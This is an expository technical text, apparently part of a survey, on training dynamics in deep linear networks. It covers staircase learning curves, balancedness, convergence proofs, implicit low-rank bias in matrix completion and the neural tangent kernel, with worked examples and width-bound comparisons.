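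A smaller initial value therefore makes the steps more distinct. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the half-learning times are 2.5τ and 6.9τ, and between 3.5τ and 5τ the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. On this plateau the weights are close to a saddle, where the product contains only the component of strength 3. With u₀ = 0.1, the times are 0.56τ and 1.1τ, so the two rises overlap and there is no plateau. Wendin and Altafini describe the same contrast in general. When training starts near the origin, the loss alternates between flat stretches and sharp drops as the network learns the singular values from largest to smallest, while training that starts far from the origin is faster and learns them all together.

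The formula needs four conditions:

- The inputs are whitened.
- The learning rate is small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation.
- The starting weights have the form W₁ = RD₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UD₂Rᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the singular directions of Φ, R is any rotation of the hidden layer, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal.
- The two diagonal matrices are equal, so that a = b for every component.

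Choosing such a start requires knowing the singular directions of Φ, which nearly solves the problem already. The formula is useful mainly because training from a small random start approximately follows it. With a random start, a and b are lists with one number per hidden unit. Near the origin, a + b grows and a − b shrinks, as in the two-number problem, so the two lists soon become nearly equal. But different components may begin with overlapping directions in the hidden layer and then compete, and the formula leaves out this competition.

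Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters on 32 input patterns. Each had 1,000 output features, generated from a branching tree so that the patterns fell into categories and subcategories. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, though the competition caused some delay.

### Depth and the starting weights

With L layers and the corresponding start, the equation becomes

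τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

For L = 2 this is the earlier equation. With three layers and the same initial product of 0.001, the half-learning times rise from 1.33τ and 3.45τ to about 3.1τ and 9.1τ.

Saxe and colleagues found that if the initial product has a fixed size and the learning rate is well chosen, the extra training time due to depth stays finite even as the number of layers goes to infinity, although it grows as the initial product shrinks. The long delays in the previous section arose because each extra factor made the initial product smaller. They also trained linear networks with up to 100 layers and 1,000 units per hidden layer on MNIST digits, trying twenty learning rates at each depth. Training time levelled off with depth, and the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the depth.

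The usual random start does not have this property. When the weights were random and scaled to preserve the average length of a signal, training time on MNIST grew with depth. Saxe and colleagues trace this to the singular values of the product. Multiplying many Gaussian matrices gives a matrix with a few very large singular values and many tiny ones, so signals in most directions die out even though the average length is preserved. Random orthogonal matrices, which only rotate and reflect, have a product whose singular values are all 1. Training time did not grow with depth when the weights started as these matrices.

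### What gradient flow conserves

The two-number problem conserves a² − b². The matrix version holds for every pair of neighbouring layers. Write G for the matrix of slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of the product W. Under gradient flow,

dWⱼ/dt = −(W_L ⋯ Wⱼ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wⱼ₋₁ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ

Multiplying by Wⱼᵀ on the right gives −(W_L ⋯ Wⱼ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wⱼ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ. Multiplying the corresponding equation for Wⱼ₊₁ by Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ on the left gives exactly the same matrix. Adding each side to its own transpose shows that WⱼWⱼᵀ and Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ change at the same rate, so

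Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ = constant

The derivation never uses the form of G, so Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, state the law for any twice differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through their product. They credit the law to Arora, Cohen and Hazan.

A network is balanced if all these constants are zero. Small random weights are nearly balanced, since the constants are quadratic in the weights. In a balanced network, all the layers have the same non-zero singular values, which are the L-th roots of those of W. The output directions of each layer also match the input directions of the next. The path of W then depends only on W itself, not on how W is factored into layers.

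### Proofs of convergence

If the layers are square and balanced, the loss shrinks exponentially under gradient flow as long as σ, the smallest singular value of W, stays above some fixed positive number. The gradient with respect to W₁ is the error W − Φ multiplied by the transpose of the product of the other L − 1 matrices. Because the layers are balanced, the smallest singular value of that product is σ^((L−1)/L). The squared length of the full gradient is therefore at least σ^(2(L−1)/L) ‖W − Φ‖², which is 2σ^(2(L−1)/L) times the loss. The loss falls at a rate equal to this squared length, so the rate is always at least a fixed positive multiple of the loss.

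Arora and colleagues keep σ away from zero by restricting the start. They require

‖W(0) − Φ‖ ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c

for some c > 0, where W(0) is the initial product and σ_min(Φ) is the smallest singular value of Φ. They call c the deficiency margin. Every matrix of lower rank is at least σ_min(Φ) away from Φ. Since the loss never rises, W can never get further from Φ than it started, and its smallest singular value stays at c or above. Their theorem covers ordinary gradient descent and approximately balanced layers of any number, provided that there is no bottleneck.

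For the example target, σ_min(Φ) is 1, so the theorem requires the initial product to be less than 1 away from Φ. The zero matrix is √10 ≈ 3.2 away, so the theorem excludes the small initialisations that produce the staircase in the loss. With three layers and c = 0.5, the formula permits a learning rate of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for this 2 × 2 problem, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss falls by a factor of e about every billion steps.

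For a network with a single output, small random starts satisfy the margin about half the time. Φ is then a single row, and a product near zero that points even slightly towards Φ is closer to Φ than zero is. Arora and colleagues give a random starting scheme that meets both conditions with constant probability in this case. They also construct examples in which training fails when either condition does not hold. How often independent Gaussian layers satisfy both conditions remained open.

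Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, dispensed with both conditions by making the layers wide. They start from ordinary Gaussian weights and make no assumption about the data or the target. Collect the network's outputs on all the training examples into one long vector. One step of gradient descent changes the error in this vector by approximately

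new error = (I − ηP) × old error

where P is a matrix that depends on the current weights. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the eigenvalues of P start within fixed bounds and stay there throughout training, so each step removes a fixed fraction of the error. The number of steps is proportional to κ ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted excess loss and κ measures how unevenly the inputs spread over their directions. Plain linear regression has the same rate.

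The required width is proportional to L r d κ³, ignoring constants and logarithms, where r is the rank of the input data and d the number of outputs. For ten layers, r = d = 10 and κ = 10, that comes to a million units per layer. Some width is necessary with this kind of initialisation, as Shamir's exponential training times for layers of width one show. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) shows that Gaussian weights need a width that grows in proportion to depth, whereas with orthogonal starting matrices the sufficient width does not depend on depth. This agrees with the MNIST experiment of Saxe and colleagues.

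### Random starts without great width

Du and Hu's networks are so wide that each weight needs to move very little, which is the lazy regime. In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization Under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved what they believe to be the first convergence result for a deep linear network with a random start outside that regime. Their network has four square layers with small Gaussian initial weights. Gradient descent reaches any desired loss in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the matrices and the other quantities of the problem.

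The proof also assumes that the loss includes an extra term penalising imbalance between neighbouring layers, and that all the singular values of Φ are equal. When the singular values are equal, the components have no order in which to be learned, and that order is what makes deep linear networks interesting. The result is still unproved for unequal singular values, for other depths and for the plain squared loss. Luo and colleagues write that no general guarantee exists for random starts with more than two layers.

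With real-valued weights, their theorem guarantees success only with probability close to ½. The reason can be seen in the two-number problem, where the balanced starts are the lines a = b and a = −b, and gradient flow from the second line ends at the saddle. For larger matrices, Menon and Yu report that exactly balanced gradient flow never changes the rank of the product, so the determinant of a square product cannot pass through zero. If the determinant starts with the opposite sign to that of Φ, which happens half the time, the product can never reach Φ. With complex weights, the determinant can go around zero, and the theorem holds with probability close to 1. An ordinary random start has probability zero of being exactly balanced, but the extra term in the loss pushes the weights towards balance.

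All these results use the gradient on the full training set. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, studied training on random mini-batches, for any number of layers and without assuming whitened inputs. The main obstacle is that the gradient grows faster than the weights do, so an unlucky series of steps might send the weights to infinity. They add a penalty to the loss, λ(½‖W‖²)^β, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in all layers and β is at least the number of layers. When the weights are large, the penalty outweighs the rest of the loss and pulls them back.

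They prove that, with probability one, the penalised loss converges and its gradient goes to zero. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink over time, slowly enough that the sum of the learning rates is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. In their experiments with three- and four-layer networks, the weights also stayed bounded under learning rates that violated the second condition.

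The theorem concerns critical points, which include saddles. For example, a run that starts with every weight at zero satisfies the theorem because it starts at a critical point and never moves. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and a critical point of the penalised loss is generally not a critical point of the original loss. Whether stochastic gradient descent converges without the penalty is still open.

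### Resemblances to nonlinear networks

None of these proofs applies to networks with nonlinear units. The landscape theorem is false for such networks, which can have bad local minima. Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks only by assuming that each unit switches on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights, which makes the network linear on average. He acknowledged that the theory did not yet apply directly to practice.

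In some experiments, nonlinear networks do behave like linear ones. Saxe and colleagues also trained a network on the data with the branching categories using tanh units, a smooth nonlinear function that levels off for large inputs. Its components appeared in the same order and at similar times as in the linear network, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights starts out nearly linear, and they do not expect the formulas to remain accurate once the weights have grown. This explanation does not apply to ReLU units, which are nonlinear however small the weights are because their kink is at zero. Nguegnang and colleagues saw their penalised loss converge with tanh on the last layer only, a small step away from linearity.

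Simon and colleagues list further similarities between linear and nonlinear networks, including sudden transitions during training and solutions that depend strongly on the starting weights. Nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, much as linear networks learn strong components before weak ones. In these studies, small starting weights, greater depth, noisier mini-batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn a few components first.

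## Completing a matrix with missing entries: which perfect solution is found

In the previous section, the data determined every entry of the target matrix, so all runs that reached zero loss had learned the same function. In matrix completion, the data determine only some of the entries. Suppose the rows of a table are people, the columns are films and the entries are ratings. Each person has rated a few films, and the task is to predict the missing ratings. The model is again a product W = W_L ⋯ W₁, and the loss is

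loss = ½ Σ (W_ij − b_ij)²

where the sum runs over the known entries b_ij. This is a deep linear network whose input picks out one film and whose output is the corresponding column of ratings. The known entries are the training data and the missing ones the test data. The hidden layers are wide enough for W to have any rank.

If the known entries match, any numbers in the gaps give zero loss, so zero loss is no evidence that the predictions are correct. If W were a single matrix, the slope for a missing entry would be zero and gradient descent would leave that entry at its starting value. When W is a product of matrices, its entries share weights, so fitting the known entries also changes the missing ones.

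Take a 2 × 2 matrix with unknown upper-left entry x, off-diagonal entries 2 and lower-right entry 1. The table compares three perfect completions.

| x | Singular values | Sum of singular values | Sum of squared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 and 1.56 | 4.12 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 and 0 | 5 | 25 |

Each completion is the simplest by a different standard. With x = 0 the entries are smallest. With x = 1 the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, is smallest. With x = 4 the matrix's rows are proportional, so it has rank one. Low rank is often the useful standard, because a few factors, such as a taste for comedies, may account for most ratings. Finding the lowest-rank completion is computationally hard in the worst case, but minimising the nuclear norm is a convex problem and usually recovers a low-rank matrix exactly if enough entries are known.

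### The nuclear norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, asked which solution gradient descent finds when nothing in the loss favours a simple one. They generated 50 × 50 symmetric matrices of rank 2 and took 300 measurements of each, where each measurement was a random weighted sum of the entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 independent entries, so the measurements left most of it undetermined. When they modelled the matrix as UUᵀ and ran gradient descent on U, they recovered the original well if the starting weights and the steps were small, even when U was a full 50 × 50 matrix. Gradient descent directly on the entries of the matrix also fitted the measurements but recovered the original poorly.

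The same contrast appeared on about 100,000 real ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, with ten ratings per person held out for testing.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation of the nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on a single matrix | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the learning rate and the starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient descent on a full-size factorisation converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute (multiplying any two gives the same result in either order), provided the limit exists and fits the data.

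The mechanism is visible in a diagonal matrix with entries x₁ = u₁² and x₂ = u₂², where the only measurement is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. Under gradient flow on the u's, the relative growth rate of x₁ is always twice that of x₂, so when x₂ has grown by a factor g, x₁ has grown by g². If both start at 0.0001, the flow fits the measurement when g ≈ 99.7, with x₁ ≈ 0.995 and x₂ ≈ 0.010, which is close to (1, 0), the solution with the smallest sum. If both start at 1, the flow ends at about (0.61, 0.78). Gradient descent on x₁ and x₂ themselves, starting from (0, 0), ends at (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest sum of squares.

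For measurements that do not commute, the evidence was numerical. Gunasekar and colleagues listed all 15 ways of choosing four known entries in a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix and tried 10,000 combinations of values for each. They dropped the problems that no matrix of the form UUᵀ can satisfy. Nearly all the remaining runs ended close to the smallest nuclear norm when the starting weights were small, but often did not when the starting weights had norm 1. In some of the larger experiments, there was a visible gap from the smallest nuclear norm even with small starting weights. The team suggested that the cause was numerical error or starting weights that were still too large, but acknowledged that the conjecture might need weakening.

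### What depth adds

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested the conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. They generated random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 and completed them with products of two, three and four 100 × 100 matrices (depths 2, 3 and 4). The learning rate and the standard deviation of the starting weights were both 0.001. With many known entries, all three depths recovered the matrix, as did minimising the nuclear norm. With too few known entries for minimising the nuclear norm to recover the matrix, depths 3 and 4 had much lower error on the missing entries than depth 2.

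In this data-poor range, gradient descent at every depth found solutions with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the solution with the minimum nuclear norm. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank, computed by dividing the singular values by their sum and taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting probability distribution. Singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.75, two equal values give 2, and a single non-zero value gives 1. The effective rank was lower at depth 3 than at depth 2. Shrinking the starting weights lowered it further at depth 2 but had no visible effect at depths 3 and 4.

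Arora and colleagues also extended the proof for commuting measurements to every depth. The theory behind the conjecture therefore could not explain why depth made a difference, so they turned to the training path. For a balanced network of depth N under gradient flow, a singular value σ of the product changes at the rate

dσ/dt = −N σ^(2−2/N) × (slope of the loss along that component)

The equation for learned strengths in the previous section is the special case in which every entry is known. The power of σ comes from the chain rule. Each layer has singular value σ^(1/N), and a change in one layer is multiplied by the singular values of the other N − 1 layers. With a single matrix the power is zero, so small and large singular values respond equally to the same slope. At depth 2, a singular value of 1 moves 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 for the same slope. At depth 3 the ratio is about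 460, and at depth 4 it is 1,000. Large components therefore grow faster and often fit the known entries before the small ones have grown.

The law requires balance, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect balance in standard networks under practical initialisations.

### A completion that no norm explains

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a 2 × 2 problem in which getting closer to low rank requires a larger norm. The off-diagonal entries are 1, the lower-right entry is 0 and the upper-left entry x is unknown. Every perfect completion has determinant x · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. As x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks, because their product is always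 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1. No perfect completion has rank one, but those with large x come arbitrarily close to a rank-one matrix.

Suppose that the product starts with a positive determinant. Balanced gradient flow never lets the determinant pass through zero, so it stays positive while the loss falls. Let r = √(2 × loss), and consider the stage at which r is below 1. None of the known entries can be wrong by more than r, so the off-diagonal entries are at least 1 − r and the lower-right entry is at most r in size. The determinant can then be positive only if

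|x| > (1 − r)² / r

At a loss of 0.005, r is 0.1 and |x| must exceed 8.1. At a loss of 0.00005, |x| must exceed 98. If the loss goes to zero, |x| grows without bound, and so does every norm of the matrix, while the effective rank approaches 1.

For common random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability ½. Multiplying all the weights by a small positive number does not change its sign, so starting with smaller weights does not change this probability. The theorem shows what happens if the loss goes to zero but does not show that it will. Razin and Cohen proved that it does for depth 2 starting from a small multiple of the identity, and in their experiments the loss also went to zero at greater depths and from unbalanced random starts. The unknown entry grew as the loss fell, most clearly with small learning rates, small starting weights and at least three layers.

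The divergence requires the lower-right entry to be exactly 0, but a weaker form of the result holds without that condition. In the earlier example, with known entries 2, 2 and 1, the determinant is x − 4. A run that starts with a positive determinant and reaches zero loss must end with x at 4 or above, where the nuclear norm is at least 5, although the smallest possible nuclear norm is 4.

This refutes the idea that gradient descent on a factorised matrix always minimises the nuclear norm, or any other single norm. The proof for commuting measurements still holds, and so do the good recoveries from plentiful data, where the solution with the smallest norm is also the one with the lowest rank.

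*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample to the original conjecture in the setting it concerned, symmetric matrices of the form UUᵀ. The counterexample is a 4 × 4 matrix whose only known entries are a 1, two 100s and their mirror images. From an infinitesimal start, gradient flow finds the rank-one completion, the column (1, 100, 1, 100) times its own transpose. This completion has a nuclear norm of 20,002, although another has a nuclear norm of 400.

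### Learning one rank at a time

Razin and Cohen proposed that gradient descent favours low rank rather than a small norm. It cannot always find the lowest rank, because that problem is computationally hard. Li and colleagues described a more specific process called greedy low-rank learning, which first fits the data as closely as possible with a rank-one matrix. If it gets stuck at a point that is not a global minimum, it adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and continues with rank two, and so on until the loss cannot fall further. Under some technical assumptions, they showed that gradient flow at depth 2 follows this path as the starting weights shrink to zero. When all the entries are known, the process learns components in the familiar order, strongest first.

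In the example with known entries 2, 2 and 1, a rank-one matrix fits perfectly, so the process stops in its first phase at x = 4. A real run starts from weights of finite size, so the second component also grows a little. Near zero, the gradient is roughly constant and points along the matrix of known entries with 0 in the missing position. The two components of this matrix have strengths 2.56 and 1.56. If both components start at 0.001, then by the growth law the weaker one is about 0.07 when the stronger reaches 1. Starting both at 0.000001 reduces this to about 0.005.

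At depth 3, the same calculation gives a leak of about 0.01 from a start of 0.001. Li and colleagues proved more generally that the low-rank path depends much less on the starting size at depth 3 and above, which makes it more likely to appear at practical scales. Their proof for these depths covers only the early part of training from a small multiple of the identity.

### Depth when the known entries share no weights

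*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) describes a further weakness of depth 2. If one can get from any known entry to any other through shared rows and columns, tiny starting weights lead to low rank, provided some other conditions also hold. If not, the rank may be higher.

The simplest disconnected case is a 2 × 2 matrix in which only the diagonal is known. *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* (Shin and Yun, 2026) explains why a two-layer network fails to find a low-rank solution here. The upper-left entry uses the first row of W₂ and the first column of W₁, and the lower-right entry uses the second row and the second column. Training therefore splits into two separate problems, and neither pushes the rows toward being proportional. With three layers, both entries depend on every weight in the middle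 matrix, so fitting one affects the other. Shin and Yun call these training dynamics coupled.

They solved a family of such problems exactly. In one, both known entries are 1, and every layer starts with α on the diagonal and α/3 elsewhere. The loss goes to zero at every depth, and the two singular values of the solution always add up to 2. The table gives the smaller singular value, calculated from their formulas. It would be 0 for a rank-one matrix.

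| Starting scale α | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.0018 | 0.000035 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.0000023 | 0.0000000035 |

At depth 2, the starting scale has no effect, because both singular values grow by the same factor and keep their initial ratio of 4 to 1. At depth 3 and above, a smaller start brings the solution closer to rank one. The columns are not quite comparable, because the same α gives a smaller starting product in a deeper network. When Shin and Yun equalised the size of the starting product in simulations with random starts, the deeper networks still ended closer to rank one.

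The case in which every known diagonal entry is 1 had been an open problem, and they solved it only for this family of starts. One exception within the family is a start in which every layer is an exact multiple of the identity. The components then never interact at any depth, and the solution has full rank. A random start avoids this exception with probability one. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) reports consistent results from simulations on larger matrices. When only the diagonal of a 20 × 20 matrix is known, a depth of 3 already strongly favours low rank.

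The starting weights also matter when a network resumes training on new data. Shin and Yun studied depth-2 networks that first fit a few disconnected entries and then continue training with additional, connected ones. By then the weights are no longer small, and their product already has high rank. These networks fail to reach a low-rank solution, although they would reach one if trained on the same data from small starting weights. Deeper networks mostly avoid the problem because their first phase of training already ends near low rank.

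*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) finds the same effects of depth and starting scale in a simplified classification model. The effective rank at the end of training was lower for deeper networks and smaller starting scales. Training often led to a low-rank solution even though another solution separated the classes by a wider margin.

### Noisy entries

A low-rank matrix with noise added usually has full rank, so a model that fits it exactly cannot have low rank. Wang and Chou (2026) studied this problem for matrices with no missing entries in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*. They proved that gradient descent started from a small multiple of the identity still passes through a low-rank phase if the noise is small enough, and they calculated how much the noise shifts the start and end of that phase.

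The two-layer formula from the previous section shows how long such a phase can last. Suppose the true matrix has a single component of strength 3, the noise adds another of strength 0.1, and both start at 0.001. The network has learned 98% of the true component by time 2τ (with τ = 1/η, as before), but the noise component does not reach a tenth of its final strength until 12τ. Between these times the product is almost exactly the true matrix, but later it fits the noise as well. Stronger noise or larger starting values shorten the phase. When every entry is known, the benefit of low rank therefore depends on when training stops.

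Even without noise, the preference for low rank is only approximate. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) describes experiments on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3 with missing entries. The ordinary factorisation gave solutions of approximately low rank at every step size and starting scale tested. A modified factorisation, with a diagonal matrix between the factors, gave solutions of exactly rank 3, or slightly higher when the data were noisy.

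### The optimiser or the model?

Changing the optimiser while keeping the factorised model can remove the preference for simple solutions. Natural gradient descent adjusts each step according to how strongly the weights affect the model's output. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, its continuous-time version leaves the missing entries unchanged, as if the model were a single matrix. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that takes steps of similar size along all the singular directions of the gradient. On deep linear networks, this version learns faster than gradient descent but loses the preference for simple solutions.

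*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the data. If guessing predicts the missing information equally well, most weight settings that fit the data must also predict well, and gradient descent contributes little to the accuracy.

The answer depended on the shape of the network. The target was a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, and the model had to fit 15 measurements. At depth 2, guessing got worse as the hidden layer became wider, until its solutions were no better than weights chosen at random without using the data. Gradient descent did well at every width. Alexander and colleagues proved the result about guessing for linear and some nonlinear networks. In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the product behave like independent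 random numbers, so fitting some of them doesn't help predict the rest.

At a fixed width of five, guessing improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent. Most deep networks that fit the data are close to rank one, because the largest singular value dominates a product of many random matrices. The proof for this case assumes a linear network and a rank-one target, and it rescales the random weights so that the product keeps a fixed size. The theorem about width does not use that rescaling, so the two results describe slightly different guessing procedures.

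## Very wide networks, and networks trained on random labels

Very wide layers also make it possible to prove convergence for networks with nonlinear units, as Du and Hu did for linear networks. In a wide enough network, each weight moves so little that the output stays almost linear in the weights throughout training. Fitting a linear function with the squared loss is a convex problem, and gradient descent solves it.

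### Why width makes a network nearly linear

Take the two-number problem again, with target 1, but give the network m hidden units, each with its own pair of weights:

f = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_m b_m) / √m

The starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. A sum of m random terms is about √m in size, so dividing by √m makes the initial output about the same size at every width.

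Suppose training has to change f by 1. If every weight moves by about 1/√m in the helpful direction, each product changes by about 1/√m, the sum changes by about √m, and f changes by about 1. The part of this change that is not linear in the weights comes from multiplying two small movements. It is about 1/m per unit, so it changes the sum by about 1 and f by about 1/√m. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01, and the nonlinear part of the change in f is also about 0.01.

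This example has an exact solution. Let K be the squared length of the gradient of f with respect to the weights, which is the average of aᵣ² + bᵣ² over the units. Under gradient flow on the loss ½(f − 1)²,

df/dt = K(1 − f) and dK/dt = (4/m) f(1 − f)

If K never changed, f would approach 1 exponentially, as it does in a linear model. The two equations imply that K² − 4f²/m stays constant. If f starts at 0 and K starts at 2, its typical value in a wide network, K reaches 2√(1 + 1/m) when f reaches 1. It grows by 41% with one hidden unit, by 0.5% with 100 and by 0.005% with 10,000.

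For nonlinear networks the corresponding change shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows.

### The neural tangent kernel

With more than one training example, the single number K becomes a matrix. For two inputs x and x′, let

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a small step that changes the output on x′ also changes the output on x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it and described its limit as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays the same throughout training.

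Evaluating the kernel on every pair of the n training inputs gives an n × n matrix K. Let e be the vector of the n errors, output minus label, and let the loss be ½‖e‖². Gradient flow then changes e as follows.

1. The weights move with velocity −Σⱼ eⱼ∇f(xⱼ).
2. The output on xᵢ changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ) · velocity, which equals −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)eⱼ. For the whole list, de/dt = −Ke.
3. The squared error therefore changes at the rate d‖e‖²/dt = −2eᵀKe.
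4. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is λ, then eᵀKe ≥ λ‖e‖², so d‖e‖²/dt ≤ −2λ‖e‖².
5. If λ > 0 throughout training, ‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−2λt) ‖e(0)‖², and the loss shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2λt).

The first three steps hold for any differentiable network. Width matters for the fifth step because it keeps λ from drifting to zero. The constant in the exponent depends on conventions. If the loss is an average over the n examples, the rate is 2λ/n.

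In a two-layer ReLU network, the kernel has a simple form. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣσ(wᵣ · x), where each aᵣ is +1 or −1 and only the vectors wᵣ change during training. The gradient with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if the unit is on (wᵣ · x > 0) and zero if it is off, so

K(x, x′) = x · x′ × (the fraction of units that are on for both inputs)

In the infinite-width limit this fraction is (180 − θ)/360, where θ is the angle between the inputs in degrees. For two training inputs of length 1, both diagonal entries of the matrix are ½, and λ is ½ minus the off-diagonal entry. At 60° λ is 0.33, at 10° it is 0.035 and at 1° it is 0.0029. For these angles, the time that guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the loss is 7, 66 and about 800. If the inputs are identical, λ is zero, and no network can fit two different labels for them. λ is also zero if there are fewer weights than training examples, because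 the rank of K cannot exceed the number of weights.

### Convergence without convexity

The squared length of the loss gradient is eᵀKe, so the fourth step also gives

‖∇loss‖² ≥ 2λ × loss

The inequality ‖∇loss‖² ≥ μ × loss, with μ > 0, is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. Wherever it holds, the gradient is nonzero whenever the loss is positive, so there are no saddle points or bad local minima. Under gradient flow, the loss then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−μt), as in the proof for balanced deep linear networks.

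This argument doesn't use convexity. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that convexity is the wrong tool for overparameterised models, even close to a global minimum. The global minima of such a model usually form a curved surface, whereas the minima of a convex function include the straight line between any two of them. In the two-number problem, the point halfway between two nearby minima on the curve ab = 1 has positive loss. The PL inequality still holds everywhere except near the saddle at the origin, because ‖∇loss‖² equals 2(a² + b²) × loss.

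The inequality only has to hold where training goes. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a test for this. Suppose ‖∇loss‖² ≥ α × loss at every point within distance r of the start. The gradient flow path then has length at most 2√(initial loss/α). If this is less than r, the weights stay in the region and converge to a point with zero loss. The test does not assume in advance that such a point exists. In the two-number problem, the start (1, 0.8) passes with r = 0.5. The start (0.1, 0.1) fails for every r, although gradient descent succeeds from there, so the test is sufficient but not necessary.

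Chatterjee uses the test to prove convergence for smooth networks of any fixed width and depth, from a specially chosen start, if the training inputs are linearly independent. That requires each input to have at least as many numbers as there are training examples. The image dataset CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition, because it has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each. When there are more examples than this allows, the usual way to establish the PL inequality is to make the network wide.

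### The theorems and the widths they require

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves convergence for the two-layer ReLU network above when the inputs have length 1, no two inputs are parallel, and the labels are bounded. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. If the width is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss shrinks exponentially to zero. The theorem covers gradient flow, and gradient descent with a learning rate of order λ₀/n².

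The kernel changes only when units switch on or off for some training input. A unit can switch on input x only if its weight vector moves at least as far as the initial absolute value of wᵣ · x. With Gaussian initialisation, a unit starts within a small distance R of switching with probability less than 0.8R. So if no weight vector moves far, most units keep their state, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

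While the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the errors shrink exponentially. Adding up the shrinking steps shows that no weight vector moves further than √n‖e(0)‖/(√m λ₀), where m is the width. In a wide enough network, this distance is too short for the eigenvalue to fall below λ₀/2, so neither bound can fail first. The guaranteed rate is exp(−λ₀t) rather than exp(−2λ₀t) because the proof only keeps the eigenvalue above half its limiting value.

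*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extends the convergence proof to ReLU networks of any depth, and to stochastic gradient descent, convolutional and residual networks. It assumes that any two training inputs are at least a distance δ apart, and the required width is polynomial in n, the depth and 1/δ. Near a random start, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, which is again a PL inequality. Because the loss of a ReLU network has kinks, a large gradient does not by itself guarantee that a step lowers the loss. A second theorem therefore limits how abruptly the gradient can change near the start.

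The polynomials are very large. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) compares them and lowers the one for deep networks. The table shows how the required width grows with n, and its value for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The last column ignores constants, depth and the distance between inputs, and sets λ₀ to ½, its largest possible value.

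| Proof | Network | Growth with n | Width for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Any depth | n²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu | Any depth | n⁸ | 4 × 10³⁷ |

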